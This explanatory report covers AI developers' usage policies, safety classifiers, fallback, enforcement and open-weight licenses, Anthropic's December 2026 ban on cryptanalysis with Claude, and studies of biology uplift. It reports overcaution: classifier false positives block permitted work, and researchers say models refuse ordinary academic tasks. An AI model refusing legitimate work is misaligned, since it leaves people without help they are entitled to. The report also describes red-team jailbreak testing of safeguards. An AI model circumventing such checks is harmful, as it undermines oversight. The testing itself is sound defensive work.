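# Developers' restrictions on the use of AI models, and who decides how AI may be used

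## What are usage restrictions and how do they work?

A usage restriction is a limit that the developer of an AI model sets on what people may do with the model after its release. The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, Anthropic with Claude, or Google with Gemini. Once a model is deployed, customers can use it in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own software. Some restrictions are clauses in a contract. Others are technical, such as training the model to decline certain requests or filtering requests before they reach it, or commercial, such as selling the model only to selected customers.

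Most developers publish their rules in a usage policy, which many call an acceptable use policy. Employers, schools and public libraries have long set similar rules for the computers they provide. Rules for AI models can also restrict research. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic banned the use of Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. This work is part of cryptanalysis, the study of breaking cryptographic systems, which specialists also use to check whether a system is safe.

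A developer writes its usage policy alone and can change it at any time. The policy applies only to the developer's users, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access, whereas laws apply to everyone in a legislature's territory and courts punish those who break them. The changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021. According to the November 2022 entry, OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications and used automated and manual monitoring instead. Policies often forbid uses that the law allows. For example, OpenAI bars the use of its models for political campaigning, lobbying and real-money gambling, which are legal in much of the world.

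Developers also publish documents about how a model itself should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. These describe the behavior the developer tries to produce through training, including when the model should decline, whereas a usage policy lists what the user has agreed not to do. A user can break the policy even when the model has behaved as it should, for example by using an ordinary answer to commit fraud. A model can also decline a request that the policy allows.

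Developers justify their strictest limits by pointing to uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm compared with the other means that person has. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued that models this capable could give attackers help they could not get from sources such as a search engine. But much of the knowledge that could help attackers is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and virologists and security engineers need it for ordinary work. Blocking it therefore limits free inquiry, the freedom to ask questions, do research and share results, which is an ideal broader than any legal right to speak.

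### From contract to appeal

Suppose an engineer who runs a company's web server has just fixed a security flaw in it. To test the fix, the engineer asks Claude Fable 5 to write an exploit, code that breaks in through the flaw.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to discover or exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, but it exempts research on systems that the user owns or operates. This is an action rule, which forbids doing something, here breaking into other people's systems, but doesn't restrict the related information. The policy also has content rules, such as its ban on sexually explicit material, which forbid certain information or text regardless of who asks or why.

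The model's training adds a further restriction beyond the contract. Developers train models on examples and feedback that favor declining some kinds of request, so the model may refuse the engineer. It has little to go on except the conversation. It cannot check who owns the server, and an intruder could type exactly what the engineer typed.

Developers also use classifiers, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a safeguarded task or when the model produces a harmful output. On Fable 5, they run on every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they also check everything else the model reads, such as files, web search results and stored memory, so an attachment can trigger a block regardless of what the user typed. They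 can also cut off an answer partway through. Similarly, OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* lists extra safety checks on biology and cybersecurity requests, which can delay or withhold an answer.

Fable 5's classifiers cover building exploits, so they will probably flag the engineer's request. A false positive is a permitted request that a safeguard blocks by mistake. Whether this request would count is debatable, because the contract permits it but Anthropic deliberately made the filter broad. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

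Many systems would stop there, but Fable 5 uses fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model, currently Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology and chemistry. The engineer sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn fallback off, in which case a flagged message pauses the conversation. API customers have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request ends.

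If Opus blocks the request too, the engineer can reword it or apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program is a form of verified access, in which a developer loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. These are requests flagged for biology, work on frontier language models, or distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one). It says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic would not charge for the engineer's cybersecurity request if it were blocked that early, but it would charge a biologist whose request the filter blocked by mistake.

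Developers continue monitoring after a conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and models of similar strength for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. A help page on Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a combination of automated systems and human review. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), DeepSeek reserves the right to review users' behavior by technical means, including risk filters and databases of the features of illegal content. Under Meta's API terms, customers instruct Meta to retain and process their content as needed to detect violations, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents.

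A developer that finds a violation can respond in several ways. Anthropic may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Google notifies the user and, after repeated violations, may restrict their whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. DeepSeek's sanctions range from warnings and deadlines for correction to closing accounts and banning users from registering again. It also commits to reporting suspected illegal activity to the authorities.

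Developers differ in whether and how they let users appeal. OpenAI and Google let users contest a decision. Anthropic's policy sets out no appeal procedure, though the company takes reports of wrongly blocked requests through a feedback button. DeepSeek promises that users whose registration details it doubts will have a chance to object, after which it decides at its "sole discretion".

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

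Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted the safeguard filters in some areas for Mythos 5. At launch, it offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In cybersecurity, they covered exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target and moving between machines inside a network. In biology and chemistry, they caught most requests. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer certain that this was enough. It acknowledged that the new restrictions were too broad and said it had prioritized a quick and safe release. By autumn, it had extended the classifiers to cover a narrow set of tasks in developing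 frontier language models.

Early on, Anthropic reported that these restrictions affected less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes most users, who never ask about exploits or toxins, so the blocks are concentrated among those who do. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development. The figure also counts correct and mistaken blocks together.

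Anthropic also tested how well the filters work. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks when it was set to block flagged requests outright and nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Outside testers working for rewards then tried jailbreaking, which means using trick prompts to get around safeguards. In over 1,000 hours, they didn't find a universal jailbreak, one that works on blocked requests in general. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

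### What the developers forbid

All the large developers share a core of prohibitions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek forbid illegal activity, the sexual exploitation of children, and the promotion of violence or terrorism. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same prohibitions for a model that people can download. Outside this core, the policies differ considerably in substance and length. Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, is the longest. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) fits on about a page. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules under a different company name, SpaceXSI, in the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

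| Developer | Text | How precise | Training other models on the outputs | Notable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage Policy, November 2026 | Fifteen groups of bans, most with several specific examples | Forbidden without authorization | No sexually explicit content; no sustained cruelty toward the models |
| OpenAI | Usage policies, November 2026 | Five groups, mostly short phrases; detailed on training and on minors | Forbidden for models meant as substitutes for OpenAI's | No political campaigning or lobbying; no real-money gambling |
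| Google | Prohibited use policy, December 2024 | Four groups with twenty short items | No rule in this policy | Possible exceptions for education, science, art or public benefit |
| Meta | Model API terms, August 2026, in the copy by ConductAtlas | General terms that refer to a separate acceptable use policy | Forbidden for competing models without authorization, in the July 2026 version | Customers answer for their own end users |
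| xAI | Acceptable use policy by SpaceXSI, August 2026 | Three broad principles with examples | Forbidden for competing models and products | No undressing of real people in images; no weapons of mass destruction |
| DeepSeek | Terms of use, March 2026 | Ten kinds of banned content, plus broad clauses on improper purposes | Expressly allowed | No "vulgar" content, and none that may upset another person |

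Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek have a general ban on sexually explicit material. OpenAI and xAI have no general ban for adults, but they forbid explicit material that involves minors or real people who have not consented. Anthropic's ban on weapons extends to targeting software, and OpenAI's covers conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. xAI names biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Google and DeepSeek have no separate rule on weapons and would have to rely on their bans on illegal or violent activity. OpenAI forbids political campaigning itself, while Anthropic forbids deception, such as fabricated endorsements or false information about voting procedures, but does not forbid honest campaigning.

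Developers differ most clearly on distillation. DeepSeek explicitly allows it, while OpenAI forbids people to use its models even to prepare training tasks or grade answers for a rival model. OpenAI says it does this because a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A rule like OpenAI's also protects the developer from competitors, whether or not it improves safety, and outsiders can't tell from its wording how much each motive counted.

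Developers preface their rules with statements of aim, but these are a poor guide to the rules themselves. Anthropic states that its policy "focuses on how our products and services are used" and that it excludes no industry as such. That fits most of the text, including the hacking rule that lets the engineer test the company's own server, but not the ban on erotic chats, which applies whatever the purpose. OpenAI wants its tools to be safe while "maximizing your control over how you use them", and xAI uses nearly the same phrase, yet OpenAI's list of forbidden uses is much longer than xAI's. The published rules are also incomplete, because Anthropic may agree different restrictions with certain government customers and OpenAI grants individual partners exceptions case by case.

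Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of five of these developers, all but Meta. They too found that Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's. Google's covered many subjects but had only a few specific clauses on each. Their main concern is that researchers often have to guess how a company interprets its own terms. They also found rules that are hard to reconcile with the company's products. For example, OpenAI's service terms said that its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health.

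Precise rules help users who want to comply, but every added clause gives them more to read, and as Davidson and colleagues note, people mostly don't read terms at all. A short policy like xAI's, in which the company asks people to use the service "to be a good human", is easy to read but leaves nearly every hard case to the company's judgment.

Comparing the texts of usage policies has limits because a written rule may not be enforced. Around the turn of 2026, Grok made sexualized images of minors at users' request and published them on the social network X, in apparent violation of xAI's existing rule against sexualizing children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). Davidson and colleagues cite a count of at least 20,000 sexualized images of women and children from December 25 on. In mid-January, xAI announced a technical block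 on editing images of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders can read the policies but have much less information about what happens afterwards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models on society. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI tied for last with 14.

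Part of that fall may be due to how it was measured. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators substantially for 2025, and because not every company sent in a report, they had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. But in some cases, a company had stopped disclosing information it used to disclose.

In the 2024 edition, several companies explained for the first time how they enforce their usage policies. In 2025, the subjects companies disclosed least about included training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effect. Without information about use, nobody outside a company can work out how often it applies a rule, or how often it applies one to the wrong person.

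### Legal force and open weights

Developers make a usage policy binding by including it in their terms of service, a contract that users accept by clicking a button or simply by starting to use the product. The obligations can be heavy on paper. DeepSeek's users, for example, agree to compensate the company for losses caused by their violations, including legal costs and fines. Users may also have to pursue disputes far from home. Davidson and colleagues point out that xAI's terms send disputes to Texas and DeepSeek's send them to Hangzhou.

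It is doubtful that courts would enforce many of these restrictions. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue against their enforceability in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). A license gives permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a right, usually copyright. But copyright probably does not cover a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, or most of what the model writes, so the developer may have nothing to license.

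The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, not someone who finds a model's answers on a website. American courts may also reject contract claims that amount to a private copyright, because federal copyright law overrides such claims under state law. Henderson and Lemley expected bans on building competing models to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful use. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

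This weakness matters little in practice for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can close an account without going to court. It matters much more for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine. The developer can then no longer filter requests, monitor traffic or cut anyone off, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, so the license is almost the only restriction left.

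Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires everyone who uses the model to follow a separate acceptable use policy, and under the Llama 4 policy users also agree not to let others misuse the model. Meta lists an email address for reporting violations. xAI's 2025 license for its open-weight models likewise requires users to follow the company's acceptable use policy, and leaves it to them to install suitable filters and human oversight. Enforcing these terms depends on somebody noticing a violation and on the company being willing to sue.

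Meta has since released at least one capable model without such conditions. It released Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026 under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source license that doesn't limit what people may use the software for.

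## Why did Anthropic ban codebreaking with Claude?

Anthropic announced the ban on December 8, 2026, citing the "accelerating mathematical capabilities" of advanced AI models. Three days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Cryptographers learn whether a system is safe by trying to break it, and some of them think that restricting the search for weaknesses will make everyone less secure.

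### The problems that keep codes safe

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In symmetric encryption, the sender and recipient use the same secret key. The standard symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which repeats a scrambling step, called a round, 10 to 14 times depending on the length of the key. Symmetric encryption works well once both sides have the key, but two strangers on the internet have no safe way to send it to each other.

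Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie introduced a solution, public-key cryptography, in the 1970s. Each recipient has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026). The two keys are mathematically linked, but an ordinary computer would take longer than the age of the universe to work out the private key from the public one.

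The link has to be a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo. RSA, a public-key system from 1977, uses multiplication. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes some trial and error. When the factors are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and repeats a kind of addition a secret number of times. Everyone can see the starting point and the end point, but finding the number of repetitions seems infeasible. Much of the web relies on RSA and elliptic curves, and Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves.

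Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts how Peter Shor found in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Shor's method also works against elliptic curves. No quantum computer is powerful enough yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore adopted post-quantum standards, which rely on problems that researchers think even a quantum computer couldn't solve. Several of the standards use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it seems very hard to find the grid point closest to a given location.

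Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A system has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and each bit it loses halves the attacker's work. Cryptographers often call a system "broken" once someone finds an attack that is clearly faster than its designers promised, even if no computer could finish running it.

### Why cryptographers attack their own systems

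When a system has no proof of security, the best evidence that it is safe is a long record of failed attempts to break it. Designers therefore publish their algorithms in full, and other cryptanalysts attack them, often for years. The cryptanalysts usually start with a weakened version, such as AES with fewer rounds, because an attack on it shows how much safety margin the full version has.

This testing has exposed weaknesses in systems that looked sound. In 2022, researchers found that an ordinary PC could break SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that had passed NIST's initial tests, in about an hour. In August 2026, researchers published an attack on McEliece, the oldest post-quantum scheme, which had withstood attacks for nearly 50 years. Preliminary estimates put the work needed to find a key below NIST's security threshold. The researchers acknowledged that AI had helped with their proof.

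Researchers have also made fewer attempts to break these systems than the systems' age suggests. The main online archive for cryptography received about 2,300 papers in 2025. AI Frontiers infers from this that the field has only a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one type of post-quantum system. AI models can follow up far more leads than these people have time for. Cryptanalysis also suits the training methods that have made models good at mathematics and programming, because it is easy to check whether an attack has recovered a key.

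### From the July results to the December warning

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was against HAWK, a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's evaluation, and nobody had deployed it as a standard. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the model took a few hours on one server to recover keys that could forge signatures in two test cases. HAWK's designers had published these deliberately weak cases as a challenge. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical method.

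Anthropic's attack roughly halves the bits of security in full-strength HAWK. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits would then take about 2⁶⁴ steps, some 18 billion billion times fewer than before. The designers could have compensated by doubling the key length, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Wetmore (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that they withdrew the scheme. Wetmore, who writes for the security company Entrust, took this as a sign that NIST's evaluation had worked.

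The other attack improved on the best known method, from 2013, for attacking a version of AES with 7 rounds instead of 10. An attacker would first need the victim's system to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, a 32-digit number, and then perform about 2⁸⁹ operations. Nobody could do this in practice, and the attack doesn't work on the full cipher. Neither of the July results affected any deployed system.

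Still, the HAWK attack showed how much a model could add to cryptanalysis. The model combined techniques that specialists already knew instead of inventing new mathematics, apparently with little expert guidance from Anthropic's staff. Other systems may have similar flaws that nobody has had the time to find.

On November 30, Anthropic published further results, this time on lattices. The work revealed a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to crack encryption* (2026). The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that an attacker would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems this way. The results did not improve attacks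 by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems.

Findings that the companies had not published caused greater alarm. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secrets. On December 2, the NSA (2026) advised everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) pointed out that the agency already had a January 1 deadline for part of this work.

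The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the same day that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name any algorithm. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticized NIST for adding little in its own statement on December 3. NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the standards that preceded them, but it did not name the affected algorithms either.

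On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. According to the companies, they do not affect the post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding their methods, and both promised stronger safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

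The New York Times has since reported that the discovery concerns elliptic curves, as TechSpot noted. Soghoian collected further clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to carry out the attack on common 256-bit curves. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, one of the most common curves, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use this word in a special sense. This evidence is indirect, and it is unclear from it whether anyone could run the attack or the curve has only lost part of its safety margin.

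### What the new rule forbids

Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* sets out the rule of December 8. It forbids users to have Claude look for "novel or improved" ways of breaking cryptography that is in wide use. They also may not have it work on solving the mathematical problems that keep such cryptography secure. The policy covers Claude in general, while the new filters run only on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

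| Task | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Finding new attacks on today's standard algorithms | Blocked |
| Finding new attacks on their post-quantum replacements | Blocked |
| Finding new ways to break the design of secure communication protocols | Blocked |
| Adding encryption to an app | Allowed |
| Finding bugs in cryptographic code | Allowed |
| Replacing outdated ciphers or fixing weak random seeds | Allowed |
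| Developing quantum algorithms unrelated to cryptography | Allowed |
| Designing new cryptography | Can be within the policy, but the filters may block it |
| Number theory and computational complexity theory | Can be within the policy, but the filters may block it |

The ban concerns flaws in a cryptographic algorithm itself, which affect every program that uses it. Most real break-ins exploit a bug in a particular program, such as generating a key from a predictable number. A developer can fix that bug without changing the algorithm.

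The words "novel or improved" suggest that a student can still ask how a known attack works. But a customer who used Claude to improve the attack on 7-round AES, as Anthropic did in July, would probably break the rule, even though the result would threaten nobody. The clause on mathematical problems is broader. Mathematicians studied factoring long before anyone used it for encryption, and a much faster method would be a major discovery in number theory as well as a way to break RSA.

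Anthropic's hacking rule lets people attack their own systems, but the announcement of the cryptography rule includes no exception for a user's purpose or authorization. The cryptography rule therefore works more like a content rule, and it applies to all customers, including those in the Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus. It gave no figure for Fable or Mythos. As with the company's earlier figure for Fable 5, the average is low mainly because few users do the work the safeguards cover. Anthropic plans to keep refining the filters to reduce mistaken blocks, which users can report.

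### What OpenAI, Google and the NSA have done

In the joint statement, OpenAI, like Anthropic, promised to stop its models from helping with new attacks, but the statement contains no detailed rule for customers. According to Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptographic research and its publication on December 6. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the eight technology companies that endorsed the government's migration guidance on December 2.

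All three developers have also paused their own AI research into cryptography at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report summarized in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, adds that Anthropic had held off on such work since October, that Google's had practically stopped in November, and that news of OpenAI's pause emerged on November 30.

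The NSA is considering more permanent rules. It has proposed requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies, and giving the agency a first look at important findings. Another proposal would limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, as The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* also reported.

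Anthropic's ban does much of what this last proposal would require, and Anthropic announced it two days after Reuters reported the proposals. But Anthropic didn't mention a government request in its announcement, and the timing alone doesn't show that the NSA asked for the ban. The NSA denies wanting to slow technological progress and describes its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. Also on December 8, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for legal limits on dangerous AI capabilities, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic restricts Claude’s cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development* (2026) reported.

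### The case for the ban

Organizations need time to replace their cryptography. A software company can often fix an ordinary bug within days, but replacing an algorithm means changing the programs and devices at both ends of every connection. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that this has historically taken 10 to 20 years. The US government had ordered faster migration before the latest discoveries, and *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) instructed federal agencies in June to carry it out. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems.

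If someone found a practical attack during this period, everyone who hadn't yet switched would be exposed. Until now, a shortage of skilled people has made such a discovery less likely. A model that can do a specialist's work would give that ability to many more people, including criminals, who could gain a lot because they have few other ways to get it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the aim as making Claude "as hard as possible to misuse" while giving defenders increasingly powerful AI.

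Anthropic has not explained why the ban includes customers it has already verified. One possible reason is that an attack on an algorithm is harder to contain than other security research. An exploit for one company's server works only against systems with the same flaw, whereas a fast factoring method would work against everyone who uses RSA. A thief could also steal the method from a well-meaning researcher. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Axios reporting that intelligence officials also fear China could steal AI developers' work and use it to break encryption.

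These arguments support a ban until most systems have migrated, but not a permanent one, and Anthropic has set no date for ending or reviewing its ban. The arguments are also much stronger for RSA and elliptic curves than for the post-quantum systems already replacing them.

### The case against it

Four days before the ban, Goldwasser argued for responsible disclosure, in which researchers first tell those affected by a discovery and give them time to prepare. But she opposed slowing legitimate research, because cryptography became strong through decades of open study and attack, and because adversaries can make the same discoveries elsewhere. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but NIST's public evaluations are based on the same reasoning.

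In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's point about adversaries to defend testing the cryptographic abilities of their own models. In the same paragraph, they announced safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. The two can be compatible, because a developer can test a model under tight security and report what it finds to the government. But Goldwasser's argument also relied on independent review, and she warned against assuming that a handful of AI companies could contain mathematical discoveries. Her article supports the companies' own research much better than it supports barring everyone else from doing similar work with Claude.

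The timing of the migration is another argument against the ban. Companies and governments are choosing the systems they will depend on for decades, so it is better for researchers to find a flaw now than after everyone has switched. The ban also covers attacks on post-quantum algorithms, so researchers lose a powerful tool for testing them just as their use is growing. Defenders of the ban could reply that a sudden attack would hurt organizations that already rely on these algorithms, but those organizations would be in greater danger if a hostile government found the flaw first and kept it secret.

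Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, was finishing an essay against such restrictions when Anthropic announced its own. He considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks broad restrictions could be a catastrophe for public research. Colleagues had told him that frontier models were refusing ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

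Grubbs expects the restrictions to slow the repairs that the discoveries have made urgent. To replace a weak system, engineers have to understand the attack, find where the system is used, and compare or design alternatives. He also predicts that large companies will negotiate exceptions while startups and academics go without, and that some researchers will move to AI companies and work there in secret.

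His colleagues' experiences are anecdotes, and his longer-term predictions may prove wrong. Engineers can still use Claude to install existing post-quantum standards and fix faulty code, but Anthropic has warned that its filters may block the design of new cryptography. His concern about repairs is therefore realistic for people who need to develop or evaluate alternatives.

Other critics had objected to the NSA's proposals before Anthropic announced its ban. Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers' ability to find flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, found similar views among major technology companies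 and independent experts. Senator Ron Wyden said that Americans would not be safer if AI companies stopped cryptographic research or let the NSA control encryption.

These objections apply only partly to one company's rule. A government restriction could bind every American developer, whereas a researcher whom Claude refuses can still try another model. That makes Anthropic's ban less harmful to research, but also easier for an attacker to avoid.

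### The NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s

The NSA has tried to get an early look at civilian cryptography before. In the late 1970s, as university researchers were publishing the first work on public-key systems, the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, warned that open publication could harm national security. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 after Inman called for talks with researchers.

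In early 1981, the group proposed a voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask them to change, delay or withhold sensitive parts. If an author and the agency disagreed, an advisory committee would examine the dispute and make a recommendation. Authors could ignore the recommendation or refuse to take part. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he considered even voluntary restraints unnecessary and harmful to research. Some authors submitted papers, but the review never became compulsory, and it fell out of use as public cryptography grew.

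The NSA's current proposal to see findings first resembles that review, though a requirement for security clearances would go much further. Anthropic's ban applies earlier in the research. The 1981 review covered papers that researchers had already written, and those who declined to take part kept all their tools. The ban prevents customers from using Claude to get a result, and they can avoid it only by using something else. But the review was meant for the whole field, while Anthropic controls only its own models.

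Grubbs sees the current restrictions as a continuation of the same conflict. He fears they could give the NSA the control over independent research that it has sought at times over the past 50 years. They would have that effect only if other developers adopted similar bans or the government required them. In 1981, researchers could take a disagreement to a committee, whereas Anthropic's announcement offers cryptographers only a way to report mistaken blocks.

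## What do the limits on biology answers block?

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skills that few people have. Developers restrict biology answers mainly because they fear that a model could replace a skilled teacher and help a novice make one. But medical researchers often need the same materials and methods as an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

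### How much do models help novices?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the study used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to pick.

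Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may instead have made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

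So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The study also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, because participants got a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. The models date from mid-2025, so the results are weak evidence of what a novice could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

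Novices gained more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

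Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups tried. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

These results are compatible, because a model can supply knowledge much more easily than manual skill. That may also affect who benefits. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic made public in September 2026, of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such research can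 also have an innocent purpose, so the cases don't establish how common misuse is. But they suggest that trials with complete beginners may leave out the users who matter most.

### When developers added stronger safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI tie their safeguards to predefined capability thresholds. Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution, before establishing whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them.

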